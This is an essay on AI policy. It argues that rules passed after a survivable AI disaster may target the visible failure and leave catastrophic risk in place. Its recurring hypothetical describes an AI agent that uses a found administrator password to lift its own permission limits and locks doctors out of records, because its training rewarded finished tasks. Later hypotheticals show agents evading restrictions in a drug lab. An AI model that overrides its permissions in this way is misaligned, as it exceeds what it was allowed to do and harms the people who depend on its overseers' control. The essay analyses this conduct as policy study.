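# Misdirected regulation after an AI disaster: rules that fix the visible failure and leave catastrophic risk in place

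## The worry and the argument behind it

A misdirected rule is one that lawmakers adopt in response to a disaster and that addresses its visible features but does little about the cause of a larger danger. In AI policy, the worry is that after a serious but survivable AI disaster, governments will regulate what they saw go wrong. The harder problem of building AI systems that do what their developers intend, and that people can stop when they don't, would remain unsolved.

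Suppose a company sells a network of eleven hospitals an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer without a person approving each step) to keep bed lists and discharge papers up to date. One Friday, a manager tells the agent to clear the backlog by Monday. A permission setting blocks it from several hundred records. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old configuration file, uses it to lift the restriction, and rewrites the access rules for the whole network, which locks doctors out of the medication records. Staff need two days to restore access. Ambulances take patients to hospitals further away, surgeons postpone operations, and four people die.

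The investigators trace the agent's behavior to its training, which was not specific to medicine. The developer had used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, and the score counted finished tasks. Agents that got around restrictions finished more tasks, so the training strengthened that behavior. The investigators put this finding in an appendix. Newspapers print photographs of queuing ambulances, and nine weeks later the legislature bans autonomous agents from hospitals. The developer leaves the hospital market but keeps using the training method for the agents it sells to banks and freight companies and for those that run experiments in its own research lab. Some of those agents also exceed their instructions.

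The ban is not foolish. Patients are safer for it, and a legislator who voted for it could defend the vote. It just has no bearing on the training method. (The case proves nothing, of course: whoever invents it gets to decide that the cause is general and that the legislature ignores it.)

### The terms

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the chance that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. An example would be people losing the ability to switch off AI systems that run power grids, factories and armies. Four deaths in a hospital network are terrible, but the harm is far smaller.

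*Alignment* is whether an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. The hospital agent was misaligned because it pursued clearing the backlog, while the hospitals wanted the backlog cleared without changing permissions. *Control* is people's ability to limit, correct or stop an AI system, even a misaligned one. The same agent on a sealed test machine with no passwords to find would be just as misaligned but much better controlled.

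A *mid-sized AI disaster* is an event in which AI causes serious, widely noticed harm from which society recovers. A draft scale in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, helps set the lower limit. On that scale, a serious AI incident includes any event in which AI leads to a death. A serious incident is a disaster if it also disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. The hospital case is a serious incident, and it becomes a disaster if the neighboring hospitals cannot absorb the patients. The upper limit is that society recovers, so even very large disasters can count as mid-sized. COVID-19 would count if AI had helped someone make the virus, and *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay on which AI disasters might prompt effective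 action, puts that pandemic's toll at 15 to 35 million extra deaths.

Perset and Aranda sort events by how bad the harm is. If the agent had tried the same trick and the old password had failed, the event would have been a near miss, which they class as a hazard rather than an incident, even though the cause would have been identical. A government that responds in proportion to harm will therefore respond very differently to two events that reveal the same thing about how a developer trains its agents.

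A *warning shot* is a non-final AI failure that could alert people to a larger danger. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* gives the example of a human-level AI system that tries to take over a data center but is stopped before it does significant harm. Some writers would not count this example because they reserve the term for events with consequences like mass death. The 2026 essay *Warning shots* uses the term broadly enough to include the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

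The word "could" in the definition needs defending because AISafety.info defines a warning shot by its effect, as an event that inspires greatly increased concern about existential risk from AI. Under that definition, a disaster that only led people to regulate hospitals would not count as a warning shot. It would then be true by definition that warning shots make people worry about the right thing, which is the claim in dispute.

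A *policy window* is a short period, often after a shock, in which a law that was politically impossible can pass. In the hospital case it lasts nine weeks. A bill requiring developers to test all agents for this sort of behavior might by then have sat in committee for three years, but it may not be the bill that passes. According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, the policies that pass in such windows are often the ones that are ready and that people perceive as easy.

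### Why people count on a disaster

The question matters because a fair number of people expect a survivable disaster to lower the long-run risk. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalled the head of a leading AI company telling him that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would get governments to regulate. That is hearsay about an unnamed person, but the attitude does not seem rare. *Warning shots* reports that many people assume governments won't act until AI does serious damage, and that many have told its author they hope for such an event. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* reports that people on the AI safety side say the same very often.

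Both of those essays reject the hope. *Warning shots* argues that a disaster is unnecessary, because AI threatens politicians' own lives and governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* is more relevant to misdirected rules. It argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people whose existing view of the world lets them see what it means. Without that view, people would see a disaster at a hospital as only a hospital accident.

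There is still a decent reason for the hope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), on which over 100 independent experts advised, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they leave society exposed. A survivable disaster, though terrible, seems to resolve the dilemma by providing the evidence and removing the opposition to acting on it. The misdirection argument is that the action that follows may still be the wrong one. If that is correct, people who put off designing good rules until a disaster makes them politically possible may never get the benefit they are counting on.

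*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists eight conditions that an event must meet before it leads to effective action. For example, people must blame AI for the event, the blame must turn into hostility to further AI development, and a well-formed policy with well-placed advocates must be available. The essay considers it quite plausible that no event will meet all eight. But its standard for effective action is high. Its authors favor an immediate halt to advancing the frontier of general AI, so they might still count an event that produced only a strong testing law as a failure. A reader who would be content with that law has reason to be somewhat more hopeful.

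AI companies have voiced a version of this worry too. In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that delay might bring "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that hampers progress and fails to prevent the risks. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put more weight on the danger of legislating too early in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He wrote that nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew the exact form the dangers would take, so early laws had a high risk of creating pointless compliance work while "missing the most crucial sources of actual risk". He therefore backed disclosure laws at that stage and binding tests only later.

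Anthropic would have to obey either kind of rule, so it has an interest in the timing. Still, the two claims are compatible. A rule can miss because it was written before anyone had seen the danger, or because it was written just after everyone had seen one instance of it. It also matters that Amodei changed his mind without a disaster. His main example of the new evidence is the discovery, with an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos Preview, that the most advanced models pose real cybersecurity risks. If that sort of evidence is good enough to base rules on, regulators can escape the evidence dilemma without waiting for a disaster.

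### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the argument runs:

1. A mid-sized AI disaster produces new rules.
2. The rules aim at what was visible in the disaster.
3. What was visible is not what would cause a catastrophe.
4. The rules weaken or displace better ones.

Conclusion: the disaster leaves catastrophic AI risk about where it was, or higher.

The hope that rules made after a disaster will reduce the risk is justified only if premise 1 is true and either premise 2 or premise 3 is false. If no rules follow, the risk stays about where it was. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, leaned towards this bleaker view because governments had not banned the riskiest virus research even after COVID-19.

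Premise 2 is a claim about lawmakers and the public, and it can be true to different degrees. A law that banned agents from hospitals would address only where agents are used. A law that required every agent, in any industry, to stay within its permission settings would get closer to the cause, and a law about how developers score agents in training would get closer still. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* gives a reason to expect laws like the hospital ban. It suggests that if armed robots suppressed a crowd in a wealthy democracy, people might blame the robots, their manufacturers and the police departments that used them, but not the upstream AI development.

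Premise 2 can hold even if everyone involved acts sensibly. Anthropic argued in 2024 against regulating AI by use, because companies sell chatbots as general products and because the underlying model, which requires a lot of money and scarce hardware to build, is the easiest thing to track. It conceded that distinctions by use may make more sense where a business builds a model into its own product, which is roughly what a hospital agent is. So there is some case for the hospital ban as a way to regulate hospital software, but it leaves the underlying model unchanged.

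Premise 3 covers two different situations. In the hospital case, a score that rewards getting around restrictions led to the deaths, and it might well contribute to a catastrophe if the same training produced a far more capable agent. The accident therefore provides information about the larger danger, and a legislature that read the appendix could use it. But suppose criminals use cloned voices to start a run on a bank. The AI did what its users asked, so no investigation, however good, will find anything about AI systems that people cannot stop. How often each situation would arise depends on what the first big disasters are like. *Will there be warning shots?*, the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they will almost necessarily come from AI much weaker than the kind its authors fear.

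Premise 3 could also be false, because a catastrophe might come from the same kind of failure as the visible disaster. Amodei wants outside testers to examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Someone who thinks engineered pandemics make up a large share of catastrophic AI risk should not call a biology rule misdirected merely because a biology disaster prompted it. The rule would reduce the total risk even though it would not address loss of control.

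The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the hardest to establish. A new federal law might cancel stricter state laws. Legislators might feel that they have dealt with AI and let the testing bill die. Bad rules might also discredit good ones. Anthropic wrote that one of the worst things that could happen to catastrophic risk prevention is for people to associate the rules it needs with "burdensome or illogical rules". But misdirected rules could also make better ones more likely. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* allows that effective governance might come through many imperfect steps, but leaves open how to tell a step forward from a step back. The hospital ban might create an inspectorate whose staff understand agents, and five years later that inspectorate might be the natural body to examine training methods, though five years may be too long to wait.

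Let $a$ be the reduction in catastrophic risk that the new rules achieve, and $d$ the reduction lost because better rules are weakened or never pass. The net change in risk is then $d - a$. Premises 2 and 3 together imply that $a$ is close to zero. If premise 4 fails, $d$ is zero, so the new rules protect hospital patients but leave catastrophic risk almost unchanged. If premise 4 holds, $d$ is greater than $a$, so the disaster increases catastrophic risk, in addition to the deaths it caused.

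The size of $d$ depends on what would have happened without the disaster. The hospital ban looks like it displaces the testing bill in both of the following cases. If the bill was going to pass the following year and the ban prevents that, the world is worse off than if the agent had never touched the medication records. But if the bill never had a chance outside those nine weeks, the legislature has missed an opportunity that the disaster created, and catastrophic risk is no higher than it would have been anyway.

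A disaster can also reduce catastrophic risk without any new rule, which the conclusion overlooks because all four premises are about rules. AISafety.info suggests that a warning shot could make AI researchers, as well as governments, more supportive of safety research. Companies also respond to lawsuits and frightened customers. If the developer in the hospital case had dropped its task-count score after the first claim for damages, catastrophic risk would have gone down a little even if the ban had missed the cause completely.

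## What makes a rule misdirected

The hospital case is easy to judge because an appendix gives the cause. For real cases, the definition must also specify a risk, and a rule is misdirected relative to that risk only if perfect compliance would leave its cause nearly unchanged. Such a rule may target visible features like the industry, the type of content or how people got access to the model.

The condition about perfect compliance separates a rule's aim from how strictly it is enforced. Suppose the legislature triples the fines for putting agents in hospitals, hires two hundred inspectors and catches every offender. The developer still trains its agents in the same way, so the stricter enforcement does not reduce catastrophic AI risk. The words "relative to a given risk" are needed because the hospital ban is very well aimed at the risk of an agent locking doctors out of medication records,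 and is misdirected only relative to catastrophic AI risk.

Other failures can leave catastrophic risk just as high, but they have different remedies. A legislature may pass no rule, or it may pass one that is well aimed but too weak. For example, it might order developers to check whether their agents evade restrictions but set the fine for skipping the check at $5,000. A bigger fine would improve that rule.

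A rule can also be too broad. A ban on all reinforcement learning would address the cause of the hospital deaths, but it would also ban many harmless systems. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe a real case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information on the internet about how to make bombs. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime by providing instructions. The draft was arguably both too broad and misdirected, since it would have covered countless harmless web pages but missed anyone who learned from a printed book.

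Finally, a rule can take effect too late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and set August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products such as machinery. These duties will not address harm that a system causes before they apply.

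### Rules that miss their own goal

A rule may also fail to remedy the harm it targets, or interfere with other things that society wants. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a 2023 Stanford University policy brief by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, calls the first problem "regulatory mismatch" and the second "value conflict".

Their example of mismatch comes from employment law. Many American companies follow official guidance to hire members of protected groups at no less than 80 percent of the rate for the majority group. If an algorithm strictly enforces that ratio, the ratio begins to resemble a quota, which antidiscrimination law disfavors. Their example of value conflict is that limits on collecting personal data protect privacy but leave government agencies without the demographic data they need to look for bias. The same conflict arises in the EU's omnibus, which lets companies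 process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, but only under strict conditions, including deleting the data afterwards.

Misdirection differs from mismatch because a misdirected rule may fully achieve its own goal. The hospital ban keeps agents out of hospitals, so it has no mismatch in the Stanford sense. A law requiring outside audits of how developers train their agents is aimed at the cause, but it would be a mismatch if developers could hire auditors who approve everything.

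Both failures come from ignorance. Guha and colleagues think misaligned regulation is almost certain when governments lack good information about the harms, risks and performance of AI systems. A disaster provides information about only one event. They therefore recommend adverse event reporting, in which a government agency collects reports of harmful AI behavior from many places, though deciding which events should trigger a report is difficult. If the agency had forty reports of AI agents getting around restrictions, and only three came from hospitals, it would be less likely to conclude that the problem is specific to hospitals.

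### Four questions to ask of a rule

Four questions help to tell whether a rule reaches the cause:

1. Would the rule have prevented this event?
2. Would it prevent the same cause from acting in another domain?
3. Does it apply during training and internal use, or only after release?
4. Would it still work on a more capable system?

Most rules written after a disaster will do well on the question about that disaster, because their drafters had it in mind. The other questions test how far a rule extends beyond it.

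The hospital ban does well at preventing a repeat of the event, but it doesn't cover other domains or internal use. It is less clear whether the ban would keep working as agents become more capable. Better agents would not make it harder to enforce, so it would still keep them out of hospital offices. But a freight company's agent might one day be able to break into a hospital network from outside, and the ban only works if that can't happen.

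Lawmakers often propose to regulate only models above a certain size, or those trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Guha and colleagues point out that such a technical threshold may miss smaller models that are still powerful, and that a developer could build several models below the threshold and combine their outputs.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, gives a good theoretical reason to ask the question about other domains. Paz argues that when regulation targets particular sectors or technical features, risk tends to move to places with less monitoring, as it does when the hospital developer turns to banks. The working paper reasons from the general theory of complex systems and measures no actual regulation, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

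A weakness of the test is that people can disagree about what counts as "the same cause". The hospital investigators could have reported that the cause was an old password in a configuration file. A law requiring every business to delete old passwords would then seem to address the cause in every domain. The training score is a better choice of cause, because changing it would have changed how the agent behaved even on systems with no stray passwords, while deleting the password would not have changed the agent at all. Choosing the cause still takes judgment, and the developer would probably prefer that investigators focus on the password.

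The answers also don't add up to a score. One "no" can be enough to make a rule misdirected if it concerns the source of the danger, but a rule with three "no" answers can still be worth having for other reasons.

### A rule about content: the EU's ban on intimate imagery

The same omnibus that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of real people without their consent. The European Commission had proposed the package on 19 November 2025 to simplify existing law, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The ban was added later because of a scandal over Grok, the AI tool of the social network X. Changes to Grok at the start of 2026 caused worldwide outrage because people could use it to make sexual images, according to RTÉ's *MEPs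 back proposed ban on 'nudification' apps*.

The ban originated in an amendment from the Greens/EFA group, which regarded the rest of the package as deregulation. Eunews (2026) reported that Parliament declared in mid-January, during the controversy, that it intended to seek a ban, and that two committees backed the amendment on 18 March by 101 votes to 9. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) called the ban "direct fallout from the Grok scandal", and the order of events supports that.

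The dates count against the view that politicians dropped the serious rules and banned fake nudes instead. The package was under way about two months before the scandal, and the regulation's stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The ban may have made the package easier to vote for. Michael McNamara, one of the two members steering it through Parliament, welcomed the ban as part of a compromise that a majority could accept. His comment is weak evidence, and it doesn't show that the postponement would have failed without the ban.

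The postponed duties would not have reduced catastrophic risk much. They address some general weaknesses, such as unpredictable model behavior, but they apply to particular uses and products. EU law places separate duties on general-purpose models, and the postponement does not affect those.

The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. Under the European Union's text, a company may not market a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also may not market a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces the material and lacks reasonable safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and detecting abuse. Users may not make the material with any system.

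If this law had applied in January, it would probably have prevented or shortened the scandal, because the misuse of Grok was easy to foresee. The wider cause was plausibly that a company released a general tool without safeguards that held up against foreseeable misuse. The ban makes companies fix this for one type of content. A company could comply fully while its chatbot helped someone write malware, although a team that learns to detect abusive image requests might well use that skill elsewhere.

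The ban doesn't cover training, because the regulation expressly leaves companies free to develop the technical capability to generate images. The ban does fairly well on more capable systems. It measures safeguards against the state of the art and takes account of attempts to get around them, so companies have to improve their safeguards as the technology improves.

The ban therefore has little bearing on catastrophic risk, but lawmakers weren't trying to reduce that risk, and the Grok scandal, however damaging to its victims, was not a mid-sized disaster on the scale of the hospital case. The regulation treats such images as sexual violence and abuse, especially against women. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supported the ban because existing law mainly governs how such content spreads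 on platforms. The ban instead covers the production of the images, which is closer to the cause of the harm, and it may be exactly the right rule for protecting victims. It would be misdirected only if politicians presented it as their answer to AI systems that people cannot stop.

### A rule about a domain: an AI-assisted biological attack

Suppose a man with some laboratory training uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack, buys materials from commercial suppliers and kills sixty people before health authorities contain the outbreak. The legislature then requires synthetic DNA companies to screen orders and laboratories to track dangerous materials.

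The rule might well have stopped him, but it would not protect an electricity company if the next attacker asked the same chatbot for help with a cyberattack. The gap between released and internal models matters less than usual here, because the supplier screens the attacker's order whichever model helped him. A more capable model might help in ways that the screeners had not foreseen, but attackers would still need physical materials.

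The same sixty deaths could have happened without anyone planning an attack. Suppose a drug company had an AI agent running its experiments, and the agent, whose training had rewarded finished experiments, got around a restriction on which organisms it could work with. The news coverage would look much the same, and the legislature might pass the same law. But the cause would be the same as in the hospital case, and under that law the developer could leave it in place in every other industry. The wording of a biology rule therefore isn't enough to tell whether the rule is misdirected.

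In the version with a human attacker, the verdict also depends on which catastrophe one expects. Let $B$ be the part of catastrophic AI risk that comes from deliberate biological attacks, $M$ the part from other deliberate misuse, and $L$ the part from loss of control. If the rule removes a fraction $f$ of the biological part and affects nothing else, the reduction in catastrophic risk, previously called $a$, is $fB$. As a share of the total, that is

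$$\frac{fB}{B+M+L}.$$

Suppose that screening halves the biological part. Someone who thinks that biological attacks make up 60 percent of catastrophic AI risk will conclude that the rule removes 30 percent of the total, which would be a remarkable achievement for one law. Someone who puts their share at 4 percent will conclude that it removes 2 percent and will call it misdirected. These two people can agree on every fact about the rule, including how well it works. (The percentages are invented, and nobody has reliable ones.)

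The formula also assumes that the parts are separate, which can understate the benefit of the biology rule. An AI system that had escaped human control might need a pathogen to do catastrophic harm, in which case screening would also reduce $L$.

Narayanan and Kapoor take the misuse objection further in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. On their view, the main defenses against misuse belong outside the model, so a legislature that responded to the attack by regulating models would be regulating the wrong thing. They argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context, which the model often lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords), but email filters and secure browsers can still stop a phishing attack.

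They apply the same reasoning to biology and conclude that bioterrorism is no more an "AI risk" than an internet risk. In their 2026 essay, they propose screening synthetic biology orders, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the defenses by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI. Guha and colleagues had already suggested that tighter laboratory regulation might deal with some catastrophic risks more readily than rules about AI, partly because people can easily strip the safeguards from a model.

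This argument is strong for biology, because an attacker has to obtain and handle physical materials, but it is harder to extend to every domain. The 2026 essay is a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who fears that AI will quickly become dangerous in many new areas, in ways even its developers do not foresee. If he is right, lawmakers who protect one domain after each disaster will keep falling behind. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to strengthen defenses across society before attacks come, but they admit that governments have a poor record of doing so and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

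Even within biology, a rule can focus too narrowly on the kind of attacker who caused the last disaster. *We're Failing to Evaluate How Biologists Could Misuse AI* (AI Frontiers, 2026) points out that most studies of AI and biological risk look at how models help novices, although experts with AI could be far more dangerous. A law written in response to an attacker who had to buy all his equipment and materials might do little to stop someone who already runs a laboratory.

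### A rule about the deployment channel: public products only

Suppose a shopping agent that anyone can download empties the bank accounts of 30,000 customers. The legislature responds by requiring independent testers to check every AI model for unauthorized actions before a company releases it to the public. One company finishes its next model in March and plans to release it in November. For those eight months, the model writes code for the company's researchers, with access to the company's servers and to the software that will train the model's successor. The law does not require anyone to test the model before it is used this way.

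This rule is much better than the hospital ban. It would have caught the shopping agent, and it applies to public products in every industry. But it does not cover internal use, and that omission may matter more as models improve, because a more capable model is more useful to the company's own researchers and could do more damage on the company's servers.

How much this gap matters depends on the harm. An image generator that can make fake nudes can harm few people if it never leaves the company, so it is reasonable for the EU to let companies develop the capability. But loss of control could begin on the developer's own computers before the model is released. It is therefore worth checking whether any bill presented as dealing with this danger covers internal use, including the AI Kill Switch Act, one of the bills that followed the Hugging Face breach.

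Regulators have a reason to leave internal use alone. Researchers test many versions of a model that never become products, and requiring outside testers for each one could slow safety research along with other work. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators are right to focus on how people use AI rather than on its development, though they make an exception for transparency requirements. A rule could avoid much of the burden by covering only internal models that can act on important systems. The rule in the shopping case doesn't cover even these, because nothing in the disaster drew attention to internal models.

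### The opposite charge

A rule can also have the reverse gap. In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that applied only to models more powerful than the best then available. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, O'Shaughnessy (2023) pointed out that this largely excused the companies from dealing with the reliability and economic effects of the products they were already bringing to market. He thinks attention to superintelligence, or AI that surpasses humans at virtually everything, is what leads policy astray.

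O'Shaughnessy wants leaders to ask whether concern about superintelligence diverts resources from known problems such as privacy and discrimination. He also wants them to ask whether that concern is being used to justify costly measures, such as licenses for training advanced models, which small companies and open-source developers would struggle to obtain. Finally, he worries that if AI becomes a matter of national security, officials will make decisions in forums that exclude civil rights groups and poorer countries.

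Part of his case is now dated. He doubted that more data and computing power would keep producing better systems, and he called the dangers hypothetical. By 2026, Amodei could point to cybersecurity risks in a model that Anthropic had built. His point about attention does not depend on that forecast. It reverses premise 4 by claiming that rules about distant dangers displace rules about present ones, and it is just as hard to prove. The White House commitments had a gap, but nobody knows whether a law on existing products would have passed if there had been no talk of superintelligence. The EU's ban on intimate imagery is slight evidence against him, since lawmakers adopted it within six months of the scandal.

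*AI as Normal Technology* offers a more fundamental reason to doubt that rules miss the main danger. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. They also expect organizations to filter out dangerous systems as they adopt AI. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

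If they are right, $L$ is small and a rule that leaves training methods alone gives up very little. Some rules against loss of control might even increase the total risk. For example, restricting who may build powerful AI would leave many products dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one model would affect many products at once.

None of this means they would support the hospital ban. They suspect that labeling a whole domain "high-risk" is a mistake, because tasks within a domain may differ more than domains do. The ban treats an agent that reads scanned forms the same as one that can rewrite access rules. They also do not object to every rule about present harms. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws on existing problems such as deepfakes.

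The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the claim that control without alignment is enough and the claim that a category of speculative risks can be set aside. It seems right to dispute the second. If a risk may turn out to be zero, that is a reason to investigate it, as the astronomers did, and Narayanan and Kapoor do call for more research. But a legislature has to decide during the nine weeks after a disaster, probably before the research is finished.

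A more specific weakness in the argument about adoption is that it relies on bad behavior looking bad while the stakes are still low. A robot that steals paperclips is easy to recognize as a failure, but in the hospital developer's training scores, getting around a restriction looked like an improvement.

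## Why lawmakers might aim at the visible failure

The legislature in the hospital case banned agents from hospitals even though it could have read the appendix. Premise 2 of the argument is that real legislatures would do much the same. Political scientists have studied for decades how disasters lead to laws, mostly in the United States, and their work supports only a more complicated version of the premise.

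### From disaster to law

The best-known account comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed people involved in American health care and transportation policy. As Birkland (2019) explains in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Kingdon divided policymaking into three largely independent streams: problems people want the government to solve, proposals for what it could do, and the political mood. A policy window opens when someone can attach an existing proposal to a problem while the mood is favorable. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs.

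Some windows open gradually as an indicator such as the crime rate gets worse, while others open because of what Kingdon called a focusing event. Birkland reserves that term for a sudden, rare event that harms a particular place or community (or suggests that worse harm is coming) and that the public and officials learn about at the same time. The hospital deaths fit this definition. If the same developer's agents had instead been getting around restrictions at a freight company and misrouting a few parcels a week, the total cost might have been high, but no single incident would have made the news. Kingdon made the same point by comparing plane crashes with car accidents. Driving is more dangerous, but a plane crash gets more attention because it kills many people in one place at one time.

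After a disaster, people offer competing explanations, and policy entrepreneurs argue that their own proposals would have prevented it. Legislators then discard proposals that are unconstitutional, politically hopeless or too hard to carry out. Public attention fades meanwhile, so supporters of a new law have to hurry, and opponents can often win by waiting.

Birkland used to think that focusing events made the causes of a problem clearer. In his 2019 conference draft, he calls that view incomplete at best, citing the attacks of September 11, 2001, as one example. The hijackers carried box cutters through airport checkpoints and entered cockpits through doors that did not lock. Congress legislated on passenger screening and cockpit security, but the attacks also revived many other proposals, such as bomb detectors and controls on airport workers, most of which aviation specialists had discussed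 for years.

That is a problem for the simplest form of premise 2, since the debate after a disaster can be much wider than the failure people saw. If the final rules are narrow, the narrowing probably happens when legislators choose among the proposals.

### How the choice narrows

After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, for example, Congress acted on the parts of the problem that it had the power to address. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that the news media and members of Congress blamed much the same things, including guns, video games, careless parents and a lack of money for prevention programs. The federal laws that followed provided harsher penalties for school shooters and money for school security and violence prevention. Congress does not run schools, the Constitution limits what it can do about entertainment, and Birkland thinks the National Rifle Association's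 influence ruled out effective gun control.

Committees could have the same effect on a smaller scale. After the hospital deaths, the bill would probably go to a health committee. Its members know hospitals and can set conditions for running them, but reinforcement learning is outside their remit. They could pass the appendix to a technology committee, but that committee would need its own hearings, which might still be under way in week ten.

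Visible features are also easier to write into law. A hospital has a license and an address, so an inspector can find out whether it runs an agent. A law against training scores that reward getting around restrictions would have to define those scores, and the developer's lawyers would look for a score that fell just outside the definition. Testing what agents do, as the testing bill proposes, avoids some of this difficulty, but somebody still has to decide which behavior counts as a failure.

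Lawmakers also often pass laws before the investigation. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, which made terrorism-related crimes easier to prosecute, in the autumn of 2001. According to Birkland, the political right had wanted many and perhaps most of its provisions for years. The official commission on the September 11 attacks was set up more than a year after they happened and reported in 2004. The hospital investigators were much quicker, finding the cause within nine weeks.

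An existing bill can be broad, though. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that the United States responded to September 11 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to do it. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence research could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. The ban might reduce catastrophic risk even if the disaster was poor evidence that a ban was needed.

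### Vivid risks and neglected ones

Legislators also respond to what their voters fear. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described how this habit can help a fear spread through a society, a process they call an availability cascade. Someone voices a fear after a striking event. Others who know little about the subject adopt it because so many people seem to believe it, and some who doubt it keep quiet to avoid disapproval. The more often people hear the fear expressed, the more plausible it seems.

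Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of waste, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for a dollar. Houses, a school and a playground followed. In 1978, after alarming newspaper stories, a resident named Lois Gibbs organized her neighbors, and the state's health commissioner declared an emergency. Two years later Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided \$1.6 billion over five years to clean up hazardous waste sites. Peer-reviewed studies by the state later found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

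Superfund dealt with abandoned waste sites throughout the country, and the Environmental Protection Agency had been drafting it before Love Canal became national news. The law did well if judged by whether it prevented the same cause from acting elsewhere. Kuran and Sunstein object that the danger was small and that fear of it drew attention and money away from larger dangers. They cite American safety rules on steering columns and space heaters that cost about \$100,000 for each life saved, and rules on some carcinogens that cost more than \$10 million.

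The worry about AI is partly that a visible failure will crowd out other risks in a similar way. After the hospital deaths, people could picture the ambulances far more easily than a permanent loss of human control, because such a loss has never happened. A legislator who said that hospitals were not the main problem would sound callous while four families were holding funerals. Kuran and Sunstein also argue that beliefs spread by a cascade can outlast the evidence for them, because people who come to doubt them still have a reason to stay quiet. That would support premise 4, since a legislature that thinks of AI risk as hospital risk may go on doing so for years.

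Their article is better evidence that this can happen than that it usually does. It examines three scares they consider exaggerated, and they admit in a footnote that their vivid examples rely on the habit of mind they warn about. They also accept that cascades sometimes draw attention to a serious risk that everyone had ignored.

Their remedies are to protect officials from sudden public demands and to rely more on peer review and cost-benefit analysis. These would not obviously help people who worry about catastrophic AI risk either, because cost-benefit analysis is hard to apply to an event with no precedent. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues criticized this reliance on experts in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), arguing that rules about risk also endorse contested views of how people should live. Some supporters of the hospital ban might think a machine should never decide who gets a bed, however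 few patients it harms. A cost-benefit analysis of accidents would leave out that objection.

### When lawmakers ask for evidence

A legislature that ignored the panic and insisted on good evidence might still pass a misdirected rule. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They cite SB 1047, a failed California bill on advanced AI models. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed it partly because there was little scientific evidence that such models caused mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed it.

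Some harms are neglected partly because they are much harder to measure than others. Developers can readily find and train away a language model's openly hostile statements about a group of people. But the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or character traits, and researchers need careful experiments to detect this. Other harms are neglected because they have no precedent. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. The earlier flights were real evidence that the shuttle was safe, and they helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

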